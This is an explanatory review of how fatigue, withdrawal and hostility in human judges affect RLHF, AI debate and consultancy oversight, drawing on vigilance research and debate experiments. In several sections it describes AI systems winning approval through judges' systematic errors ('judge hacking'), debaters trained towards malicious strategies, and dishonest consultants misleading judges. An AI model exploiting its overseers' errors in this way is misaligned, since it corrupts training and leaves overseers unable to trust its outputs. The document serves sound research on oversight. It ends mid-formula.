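# Judge fatigue, withdrawal and hostility in human-judged AI oversight

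## What does human-judged oversight ask of the judge, and how can the judge fail?

Human-judged oversight uses people's verdicts to train AI systems or check their output. The person giving the verdict, called the judge, may compare two answers from a chatbot, or read an argument between two AI systems and decide which is right. Developers use judges because much of what they want, such as a fair summary or useful advice, is hard to write down as a rule that a computer could apply. People can often tell a good answer from a bad one even when they can't state the rule. But these methods all rely on the verdict reflecting the quality of the answer rather than the judge's condition, and judges have limited attention and patience.

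Much of this is paid work done on a large scale. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that data platform workers do for the company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges, not all of them ratings. AI models now do part of the judging too, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes an economic shift in that direction.

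### Preference comparisons and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common training method. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviour and receives a numerical reward for it, so somebody has to supply the rule that determines the reward. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLHF replaces a hand-written rule with a model of people's preferences.

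A judge whose job is paid labelling is usually called a rater. The rater reads a request and two AI answers to it, picks the better answer, and goes on to the next pair. Developers use the records of these choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores any answer by how much people would probably like it. They then train the first model to write answers that score highly.

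In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) give two reasons for training a reward model on human judgments. They assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, and the reward model spares people from giving feedback on everything the system does. But the model also applies what it learned from each pair of answers to many others that no person will read, so both careful and careless choices affect how it scores them.

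### Debate and consultancy

Comparing answers works only while the judge can tell which is better. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate for questions where the judge can't. Two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and training pushes both systems towards whatever wins. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues leave for experiments to test.

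In their example, one debater proposes a holiday in Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and if the first has no answer to that, Bali wins. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports beforehand, but does need to read to the last line, because the apparent winner changes twice.

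In this game a debater can win by exposing one bad point among several, whereas in an ordinary argument people weigh up everything each side said. Irving and colleagues expected that judges might find this rule unintuitive and go on believing a debater's moving argument even after hearing a misleading one from the same debater. They also worried about length, and imagined a debate of a hundred statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. Because human time is expensive, they suggested training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it decide most debates. The human verdicts would then serve as training data, as the rater's clicks do, and have an equally wide effect.

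Some versions give the judge more to do. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge writes questions and comments each round, states how probable each answer looks, and chooses when to stop, which means deciding whether another round would be worth the trouble. For most of the experiment, people took the place of AI debaters.

The same researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser. The adviser argues for one of two answers, picked at random, so half the time it is the wrong one. The judge reads the adviser's case, asks questions, and decides when to end the session and how far to believe the adviser. There is no opponent to point out flaws, so the judge has to work out alone what to doubt. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a non-expert also faces a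 single source that may be unreliable. However, a consultant assigned the wrong answer is trying to mislead the judge, whereas a chatbot may only have drifted into saying what people like to hear.

### Recursive reward modelling

Some outputs are too long or too technical for anyone to evaluate alone. For these, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which trains an AI assistant on a simpler task with ordinary reward modelling, uses it to help the human evaluate a harder one, and repeats the process. Their example is a system trained to write a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would be too slow, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The human reads these reports and judges the book. The human also judged the assistants earlier, while they were learning to write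 such reports.

So the judge reads less and bases more of the decision on each page. Someone also has to split the evaluation into parts and recombine them. The parts must cover every aspect, because the new system may do anything with one that nobody assesses. With each new system in the chain, the human does a smaller share of the work and takes more on trust. Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes in a narrow assistant grow into larger ones in the next system or whether the process can reduce them.

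### Fatigue, withdrawal and hostility

*Fatigue* here means a decline in the quality of judgement caused by time or effort already spent judging. For example, a rater who starts comparing medical answers at nine o'clock might soon catch a dose that is ten times too high. Just before noon, she might miss the same kind of mistake, even though she is still reading every line and trying.

*Withdrawal* means giving less effort than the task needs. It includes stopping early, skimming, answering at random, passing the work to an AI, and quitting. For example, a judge who is able to follow a debate about a software bug might read only the opening statements, scroll past the four rounds of rebuttal and vote for whoever spoke first. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models the rater mathematically as either fully committed or labeling at random. The paper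 assumes these two states rather than observing them, but its model correctly attributes the failure to the rater's effort rather than ability.

*Hostility* means antagonism in the tone of an argument or in the judge's feelings towards a debater, a system or the task. For example, a judge might take a dislike to a debater that calls its opponent's arithmetic embarrassing, and two rounds later dismiss a correct point because that debater made it.

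One failure can easily lead to another. A tired judge may start to skim, and an irritated one may quit. The failures are still worth distinguishing, because a rest might help the medical rater but would not help the man who scrolled.

Fatigue, withdrawal and hostility all belong to the rater's state, meaning attention, mood and energy at the moment of judging. Most discussion of bad judging concerns other causes. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, lists several reasons why people may fail to give the right answer: they may have cognitive or ethical biases, lack expertise, or have too little capacity to work the problem through, and some answers depend on the community in question. These limits mostly persist from one day to the next. A rater's state can change within hours, so a qualifying test taken at nine will not reveal that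 the same person judges badly at noon.

There is some sign of such movement in a related task. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied experts' evaluations of proposals and concluded that subjective evaluation is "temporally unstable". Instability alone is not evidence of fatigue, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

The distinction between a judge's temporary state and lasting biases is not sharp, because the state may strengthen or weaken a bias. Belief bias, for example, is the habit of rating an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Irving and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which this bias varied with time pressure, though another experiment found no such effect. They also cite one in which, perhaps surprisingly, strong negative emotion reduced it.

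### Random and systematic error

The damage from bad verdicts depends on whether the errors consistently favour one kind of answer. Suppose a rater picks the better of two answers 90% of the time when reading properly, but reads only half the pairs and clicks at random on the rest. The rater will be right 70% of the time. If a thousand such raters judge the same pair, about 700 will favour the better answer and the majority will almost certainly be right, so their withdrawal only wastes money.

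Suppose instead that the raters pick the longer answer on the pairs they don't read, and that on this pair the longer answer is worse. They are now right 45% of the time, although they are withdrawing exactly as much as before. About 550 of a thousand verdicts go to the wrong answer, and collecting ten thousand would only make the wrong result more certain.

The first kind of error is random and the second systematic. If each score equals the true quality plus a fixed bias $b$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the average of $n$ independent scores differs from the true quality by $b$, give or take about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Using a hundred times as many judges cuts the noise in the average to a tenth but doesn't change $b$. Irving and Askell use Condorcet's jury theorem to make the corresponding point about voting, that a majority vote turns weakly good judgement into strong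 judgement but makes weakly bad judgement worse.

Training makes a judge's bias more dangerous because the system being trained can learn where the bias lies. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares the system to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and may learn to write answers that earn high marks even though the student knows they are flawed. Judge hacking is when a trained system wins approval through the judge's errors instead of by being right.

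A low error rate offers less protection against this than it seems to. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines the problem in debate. A protocol can correct for random errors in human answers by asking often enough, but if the human is systematically wrong, it has to find different questions that avoid the error. The post considers assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but notes that trained debaters might steer the exchange towards strange questions that fall mostly inside that fraction.

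The harm from tired, absent or angry judges therefore depends largely on what they do instead of judging. More data can correct the resulting errors if they guess, but not if they all use the same shortcut.

### The judge and the amplifier

Irving and Askell argued that debate amplifies whatever judge it has, so it would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below. Honest debaters can help some flawed judges reach verdicts they would not have reached alone, such as a judge who is biased but willing to adjust once somebody exposes the bias, or one who can check facts but doesn't know which facts to check. But if a judge happily accepts misleading evidence for what they already believe and won't hear the rebuttal, the best strategy may be a malicious one, and training will lead debaters to it.

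They called the threshold model "only intuition". They noted that the region in between could be very large, or that the threshold could differ so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many. They did not know which side of the threshold people are on.

The argument is about ability and does not address tiredness. But if a judge's effective ability drops during a session, the same person could start above the threshold and finish below it, and the debaters would be trained on verdicts from both parts of the session. The theory behind debate leaves this possibility out. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play a debate can settle very hard problems (the class computer scientists call PSPACE) before a judge capable only of quick, simple checks. The judge in that proof is a fixed algorithm, which returns the same answer to the same transcript every time.

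AI systems in 2019 could not yet hold a real debate in natural language, so Irving and Askell asked social scientists to run debates with people in all the roles. They wanted to know how well untrained people judge, whether good judges can be distinguished from bad ones, whether judging skill carries over between subjects, and whether training improves it. They also asked which kinds of question people answer best, whether teams outperform individuals, and whether some styles of debate are easier to judge. They suggested that calm, factual statements might help and arguments designed to stir strong emotions might hurt, "or, counterintuitively, it could be the other way around."

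That last question nearly covers hostility. None of the questions is about how long a judge can keep working, although Irving and Askell thought the full programme might need thousands to tens of thousands of people and up to tens of millions of short interactions.

Irving and Askell's own trials were small and informal. In one, two experts argued over how fast a quantum computer could solve a certain logic problem while a layperson asked questions, and others then judged the transcript. The instructions capped the debate at 3,000 words and asked judges to take no more than 15 to 20 minutes. Every judge identified the liar. In an earlier debate, even the layperson asking the questions had sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. Irving and Askell offered the transcript as an illustration, not as data, and a single 20-minute sitting could hardly have shown how people judge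 in their third hour of work.

### Alignment as a human problem

UK AISI has since taken up this programme. In its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, it calls the problem "systematic human error" and credits Irving and Askell for the initial thinking. It lists limited attention among the causes, along with idiosyncratic expectations, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. AISI asks how to collect and combine verdicts from judges with these limits so that the trained system still turns out good. It suggests giving more weight to verdicts that judges feel sure of, which would help with tired judges only if they notice that they are tired. It also asks whether giving judges more time to reflect would improve training enough to make up for the smaller number of verdicts.

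*AI alignment is a human problem*, an AISI paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues that human judgement enters at every stage of training, from curating data to auditing the finished system, and that researchers have barely examined the cognitive and social properties of that judgement. It names five bottlenecks in human supervision: "limited attention and throughput", biased and context-sensitive judgement, conflicting values, weak reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and the difficulty of verifying work beyond one's expertise.

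Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues' workshop paper *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026) examines what human feedback signals measure. The distortions it lists include satisficing, which means settling for the first option that seems good enough. Satisficing is hard to tell from mild withdrawal. According to the paper, psychologists have studied such habits for decades, but researchers have rarely applied that work to people evaluating open-ended text.

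## Does judgement get worse the longer people judge?

Research on how attention fades began with people watching screens, which is much duller than comparing two AI answers. Radar operators in the Second World War detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch, as Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) recount in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They also missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

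Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports Mackworth's finding that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could shrink or remove it, while urging the observers to pay attention had no effect. If the observers had used up some mental resource, answering the phone shouldn't have restored it.

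### Missing more, or objecting less

A falling detection rate can have two quite different causes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists brought to the problem in the early 1960s, separates them. An observer's sensitivity, $d'$, is how well she can tell a target from a non-target. Her criterion, $c$, is how much evidence she wants before she reports one. If $H$ is the share of targets she reports, $F$ is the share of non-targets she reports by mistake, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, then

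$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

A hypothetical rater checks medical answers for dangerous doses. At 9 a.m. she flags 84% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 16% of the good ones, which gives a sensitivity of $d' = 2$ and a response bias of $c = 0$. By noon she flags only 69% of the bad ones. If she also flags 31% of the good ones, her sensitivity has halved. But if she flags only 7% of the good ones, her sensitivity is unchanged and she has only become more reluctant to flag answers. Lost sensitivity is clearly fatigue. Whether extra reluctance counts as a decline depends on how much worse a missed overdose is than a false alarm.

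Researchers have disagreed about which of these happens since 1963, when two teams published opposite answers. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues that seemed to settle the question. Across 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, sensitivity usually fell during the session, with an average effect of 0.71 (measured against each study's error term, so not comparable with the effect sizes later in this section). Thomson and colleagues later objected that in many modern experiments people make almost no false alarms. When such a person becomes more reluctant, $H$ falls but $F$ is already too close to zero to fall much, so the formula shows a loss of sensitivity even though there was none. In their own experiment, people watched for words naming four-legged animals, and some of the other words named animals without four legs, to tempt them into false alarms.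 When the researchers compared only the targets with these tempting words, they no longer found a loss of sensitivity, but people still became more reluctant.

Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to dismiss sensitivity loss altogether, but they also suggest that people may sometimes stop attending for a moment and miss whatever comes. One re-analysis of a large data set found evidence for such lapses instead of the sensitivity loss reported earlier. The distinction matters somewhat in practice for human oversight, because a judge who lapses is closer to withdrawal than to fatigue. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), introducing the collection *Advances in vigilance research*, still call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its cause an open problem.

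### Rare errors

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, however long they have been looking. In laboratory searches, making targets rare can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30 or 40%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which at most 30% of the displays held a target with one in which about half did. When targets were rare, people's criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme results and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

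The shift was larger, by about one standard deviation, when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Being told "correct, nothing there" dozens of times in a row teaches people to expect nothing. A rater judging answers that nobody else has checked gets no such feedback, so the laboratory figure may overstate her problem. She may even have the opposite problem. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people broadened it to include items they would previously have left out. A rater flagging rude answers from a model that is growing politer might begin to flag blunt ones. In more realistic search tasks without feedback, though, the usual reluctance to report finding something disappeared, but people did not reliably broaden the category either.

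People can easily mistake the effect of rarer errors for fatigue. If a model makes fewer gross errors each week as its training goes on, the people checking it may miss a growing share of them, however well rested they are. Rarity and fatigue may also overlap in their effects on attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and stated their conclusion in the paper's title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

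### Experts at work

Missing a signal in a laboratory test doesn't have the serious consequences it can have in real work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 papers in the medical database Medline on the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to detect signals as they keep watching for them, but found only four studies that had tested it in real work. A brief wartime report on radar operators found the decline. A study of 16 radar operators handling live air traffic did not, and neither did one that let baggage screeners work for up to an hour instead of the usual 20 minutes.

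In the fourth study, 148 radiologists read breast X-rays from 610,104 women in Norway. Over the first hundred cases after a break, cancer detections fell by 5% and false alarms by 19%.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then studied 360 experts who read the X-rays of 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme. The experts worked at their own pace and took breaks when they liked. They detected cancer at the same rate over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. The time they spent per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, almost entirely because they raised fewer false alarms.

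Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe this as improving accuracy, and it is in the sense that more decisions were correct, but $d'$ did not rise. The experts became more reluctant to call women back, as laboratory observers do. This did no harm because they had started out so cautious that the cases they no longer called back showed only minimal signs of cancer. The Norwegian radiologists may have made the same shift from a less cautious starting point and missed a few cancers as a result, although the two populations differ in other ways.

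Laboratory results in radiology look worse than the English result. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six experiments in which between 8 and 22 people read up to 100 images containing unusually many abnormalities. The obvious difference is that a volunteer's miss harms no patient. A rater choosing between two chatbot answers is closer to the volunteer in that respect, so the English result may understate how much her judgement worsens over time.

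### The parole judges

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011). Eight experienced judges made the rulings on 50 days over ten months, according to Columbia Business School's *how extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011). Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. About 65% of prisoners got a favourable ruling at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested, cautiously, that mentally depleted judges fall back on the easiest ruling, which is to refuse and leave things as they are.

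The study counted favourable rulings, not mistakes, so it can't show whether the judges were worse at the end of a session or too generous at the beginning. There is also good reason to doubt its result, because Weinshall-Margel and Shapard learned from people involved in the hearings, including a panel judge, that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation, but didn't report whether it was still as steep.

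Glöckner (2016), who recounts this exchange in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found a subtler problem. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Imagine a judge who never tires and never errs, but who wants her lunch and won't start a case that looks too long for the time left. With 15 minutes to go she will start practically anything. With five minutes to go, only 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, against 46% of the unfavourable ones. Favourable cases make up 36% of the total, so among the cases she could still start their share would be

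$$\frac{0.36 \times 0.12}{0.36 \times 0.12 + 0.64 \times 0.46} \approx 13\%.$$

The long case the judge put off then opens the next session, which pushes the favourable rate at the start of that session above 36%. Glöckner simulated a judge who puts off long cases in this way and got a curve of much the same shape and size as the real one.

The real judges may still have been affected by hunger or tiredness. The simulated judge has to guess roughly how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues maintained that the real judges didn't know the details in advance. When Glöckner removed that foresight, the simulated drop shrank to roughly 15%. Even that drop appeared only after Glöckner left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis had, and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before. So the simulation casts much more doubt on the size of the effect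 than on its existence.

The fall from 65% to 5% was suspiciously large in any case. It corresponds to a standardised effect of $d = 1.96$, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. The proposed explanation was ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited store and that making decisions runs it down. A meta-analysis that Glöckner cites estimated the effect of depletion at between $-0.10$ and 0.25 after correcting for publication bias. In 2016, 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants ran the same depletion experiment and found an effect of $d = 0.04$, which they could not distinguish from zero. Depletion may be stronger in a courtroom than in a laboratory, as Glöckner allows, but to explain the fall it would need to be about eight times the largest of those estimates.

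### Decision fatigue in the field

Researchers have since reported decision fatigue in many other jobs, including among doctors, who prescribe more antibiotics and opioids later in the day. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) complain that almost any pattern over a working day can be interpreted as fatigue if the researcher decides what fatigue should look like after seeing it. They therefore fixed their predictions and analysis, and had a journal accept the plan, before getting the data.

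The data covered 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, taken by 174 nurses who rated on a five-point scale how urgently each caller needed care. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often give their usual rating for that sort of complaint, and that they would give higher ratings out of caution.

The study compares two groups of nurses who work alongside each other in the early afternoon, one near the end of the morning shift and the other just arrived. Incoming calls go to either group more or less at random. The morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had been there for just over half an hour and had taken about four. Yet across 9,648 calls, the morning nurses' urgency ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations higher, and their odds of giving their usual rating were 1.07 times as high,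 with a credible interval from 0.94 to 1.20. A second comparison, of calls just before and just after a break, found small differences opposite to the predicted direction. In each of the four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one.

Andersson and colleagues found no evidence of decision fatigue, even though nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. That increase doesn't show fatigue by itself, because people who ring at midnight are probably not the same mix as those who ring in the morning, and they can't go to a clinic that has closed.

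This is good evidence against a large shift towards caution or habit after six hours of skilled work. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because nobody recorded whether the nurses were right. If tired nurses made more mistakes in both directions, their average rating would stay the same, and the only sign might be a slightly smaller share of usual ratings.

Some evidence that judgement does get worse comes from work where the answers can be checked later. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts. The more forecasts an analyst had issued that day, the less accurate the next one was and the more the analyst relied on shortcuts. But accuracy would also fall during the day without fatigue if analysts started with the companies they know best.

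### Nine million labels

Online labelling is closer to the daily work of AI raters. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, expected to find workers' quality declining sharply. They followed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, through about nine million annotations of photographs over periods of three to nine months. Some workers described images, some wrote questions and answers about them, and others checked whether those questions and answers were right. The busiest 1% of describers each put in the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy hardly moved:

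| Task | Workers with 100+ tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The checkers also got about 25% faster, going from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4.

"Accurate" here means that a majority of workers agreed, so if everyone became careless in the same way, they would still count as accurate. To check for this, Hata and colleagues sent 15,000 items to new workers six months later and got the same majority decision 99.3% of the time. They also checked 1,000 items themselves and agreed with the majority on 98.2%. A shared decline in standards therefore seems unlikely.

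Accuracy did miss one kind of decline. Workers' phrasing became a little more repetitive over time, and about 7% of the describers ended up writing generic phrases that would fit almost any picture, which are true and close to useless. (Later sections deal with raters who put in no effort at all.)

To find out why most workers were so steady, Hata and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,134 people, who had to score either 96% or 70% on hidden test questions to have their work accepted. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, so people with the lower threshold weren't doing just enough to pass. But of the 267 workers who had to score 96% and could see their score, 200 stopped working once they fell below that threshold.

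The table does not show that labelling for a whole evening is harmless, because the study measured time as a share of each worker's total output, spread over weeks. If a worker's accuracy fell in the third hour of every session and recovered by the next day, the drop would be spread evenly along the whole curve and would not appear as a decline. The workers could also stop whenever they felt tired, and many probably did.

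### What can hide or imitate fatigue

All of these studies face the same accounting problem. The average accuracy of the verdicts at a given point in a session is roughly

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{skill of those still working} + \text{practice} - \text{fatigue} - \text{difficulty of the cases},$$

and a graph of accuracy over time shows only the total.

Dropout can hide fatigue. Suppose 50 raters are right 90% of the time and another 50 are right 70% of the time, so the group averages 80%. During the project, every rater's accuracy falls by four percentage points, and 40 of the weaker raters quit. The remaining 60 now average almost 83%, so the group appears to have improved. Hata and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each person with their own earlier work, though the result then applies only to people who stay.

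Practice also hides fatigue, because it improves judgement while fatigue worsens it. A night's sleep should remove the effects of fatigue but not those of practice, so the two can be told apart. The mammography experts' callback rate partly recovered after a 20-minute break and recovered further after a night away, so their growing reluctance was temporary, not learned. Andersson and colleagues instead accounted for practice by comparing shifts staffed from the same pool of nurses.

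Case order can produce a pattern that looks like fatigue, as it may have done in the parole hearings, so studies usually randomise it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite evidence of a different order effect, in which judges alternate their rulings more than they should, as if several decisions one way made the opposite decision due. Random order helps here too, because it keeps that habit from producing a steady trend across the session.

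An even better method is to have people judge the same cases both early and late, as in the trial that produced the English mammography data. Its protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, explains that two experts read every woman's X-rays and normally take a batch in the same order, so if both tire towards the end, the same women get two tired readings. The trial reversed the order for one expert, so that one saw each case early and the other saw it late. This made no difference to how many cancers they caught in short sessions. But callbacks and reading times fell for both experts as they worked through a batch, which a run of easy cases at the end could not explain.

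The same approach would reveal drift in essay markers, a gradual change in the standards they apply. An examiner could put one essay near the top of some markers' piles and near the bottom of others', then compare the marks. Giving the essay to the same marker twice would be simpler, but she might remember it.

Even in the mammography study, the experts decided when to stop. An expert who stops when she feels tired makes no judgements while tired, so the study can't show how fatigue would affect them. Testing that would require session lengths assigned at random and cases whose right answers are already known.

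### A judge reading AI arguments

All this evidence comes from tasks related to judging AI debaters or advisers, some more closely than others. The Swedish nurses are probably the best match for consultancy. A typical call lasts six to seven minutes, during which the nurse listens, asks questions and reaches a decision on incomplete information. If she can do that 26 times without leaning noticeably towards caution or habit, a consultancy judge might be able to do the same over a working day of short sessions. The main difference is that the nurse's callers seldom try to mislead her.

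Speeding up is more worrying when people are reading arguments. Mammography experts can safely spend a quarter less time reading, perhaps because they take in the gist of an image at a glance, in some cases within a quarter of a second. Judges can't get the gist of a debate transcript that way, and one who skimmed the end of the Alaska and Bali debate could have picked the wrong side.

Growing reluctance to object would have different effects in different protocols. A rater who must choose between two answers can't say that she found nothing wrong, so a stricter criterion can't appear as fewer objections. She can still lose sensitivity. In one of the two 1963 studies, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that targets became harder to detect over time even when observers had to make a forced choice. A consultancy judge has to decide whether her doubts are strong enough to reject the adviser's answer.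 If she grows more reluctant to do so as the day goes on, her judgements will become systematically biased towards the adviser, including when the adviser is arguing for the wrong answer.

A direct test would need to be fairly large. Suppose fresh judges get 80% of debates right and tired judges get 75%. An experiment would need about 1,100 verdicts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if each judge gave several verdicts. Irving and Askell allowed 15 to 20 minutes for reading one debate, so the judging would take at least 550 hours, plus the time needed to tire half the judges.

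## Why do debate judges stop before the question is settled?

A judge who decides when a debate ends can give a bad verdict by stopping too soon, even without being tired. The most detailed record of this comes from an experiment by Michael and colleagues, who let judges choose when to stop and then examined each wrong verdict from the all-human sessions to find its cause.

### The experiment

Nineteen people took part between February and August 2023, serving as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. They debated reading-comprehension questions about old science-fiction stories, which the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. The researchers chose questions that most people had answered incorrectly after 45 seconds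 with the story but everyone had answered correctly with unlimited time. Because the stories were fiction, judges had almost no basis for choosing an answer beforehand, and in 91% of debates they started within five percentage points of 50-50.

The two debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, and then took turns. Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 quoted from the story. For consultants, both limits were twice as high. The software highlighted quotes from the story so that the judge knew they were real. After each round, the judge updated the probabilities and either ended the session or accepted a small penalty to continue.

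In some sessions OpenAI's language model GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters or the human consultant. The judge was always a person.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers added consultancy and the AI debaters partway through, so the mix of judges differed between settings, but the gap barely changed when they controlled for who was judging (p = 0.049). GPT-4 was bad at deception, which probably made its consultancies easier to judge than the human ones.

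### Twenty-four wrong verdicts

The judges got about 24 of the 154 human debates wrong, and about 25 of the 96 human consultancies. Michael and colleagues tagged each of these with everything that seemed to have contributed, so one session can carry several tags. They published percentages, which correspond to roughly these numbers of sessions:

| What went wrong | Human debates | Human consultancies |
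|---|---|---|
| Honest side made poor use of the evidence | 46% (11) | 20% (5) |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% (9) | 20% (5) |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 29% (7) | 24% (6) |
| Judge ended the session after one round | 25% (6) | 8% (2) |
| Judge misread the question | 17% (4) | 4% (1) |
| Judge changed sides and stopped at once | 8% (2) | 4% (1) |
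| Rhetoric and style swayed the judge | 8% (2) | 8% (2) |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% (13) |

A quarter of all mistakes is only six debates. Adding the two last-minute swings makes eight, or a third of the mistakes. One more round probably wouldn't have corrected all eight, but if it had, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%, close to the 92.5% ceiling that the researchers estimated from flaws in the questions.

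The table also has no comparison group. The researchers tagged only the sessions that judges got wrong, so the tags can't show how often judges stopped after one round and were right. If judges also stopped after one round in a quarter of the correct debates, we would have no sign that stopping early did any harm. The researchers also knew that each verdict was wrong, which makes it easy to see a judge as hasty.

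Still, there is good reason to expect harm from stopping early. The debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's, so a debate that ends after one round contains no rebuttal, and a lie in either statement goes unanswered. A last-minute swing creates the same problem in later rounds. If the judge finds a new reason to prefer the other answer and then ends the debate, neither debater can point out flaws in that reason.

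One of the hand-picked transcripts that Michael and colleagues published shows a judge stopping early. The question asked what the end of a story reveals about its opening scene, in which the narrator, Robert, has killed a man called Peter. The correct answer was that Robert feels emotional about it despite being so logical. The debater defending that answer quoted the first paragraph, where Robert has a tear on his cheek. The opponent retold the plot and quoted Robert calling himself a being of logic. The judge objected that the first debater was relying on early material, even though the question was about the opening scene. The judge then stopped with 70% on the wrong answer, explaining that "there is likely to be no follow up."

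In another transcript, a further round let the judge correct a mistake. The debaters disagreed about why a Russian spy sold small arms to some Cubans, and the first debater quoted a line about the police finding "a cache of small arms" on them. After round one the judge leaned 70% towards the wrong answer because, the judge wrote, the first debater hadn't mentioned arms. The debater protested, and the judge admitted the mistake in the next round, adding "not sure where I was mentally last week". By the end the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer. If the judge had stopped after round one, this would have been the tenth debate decided wrongly because of inattention.

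The phrase "last week" matters because participants could take their turns whenever they liked, although the researchers also set aside times for them to work together. Another round could therefore mean coming back days later to a half-remembered plot, which is more trouble than reading another 1,500 characters straight away.

### What another round is worth

Michael and colleagues gave judges a score for every session and ranked them on a leaderboard by their average. The score was

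$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t,$$

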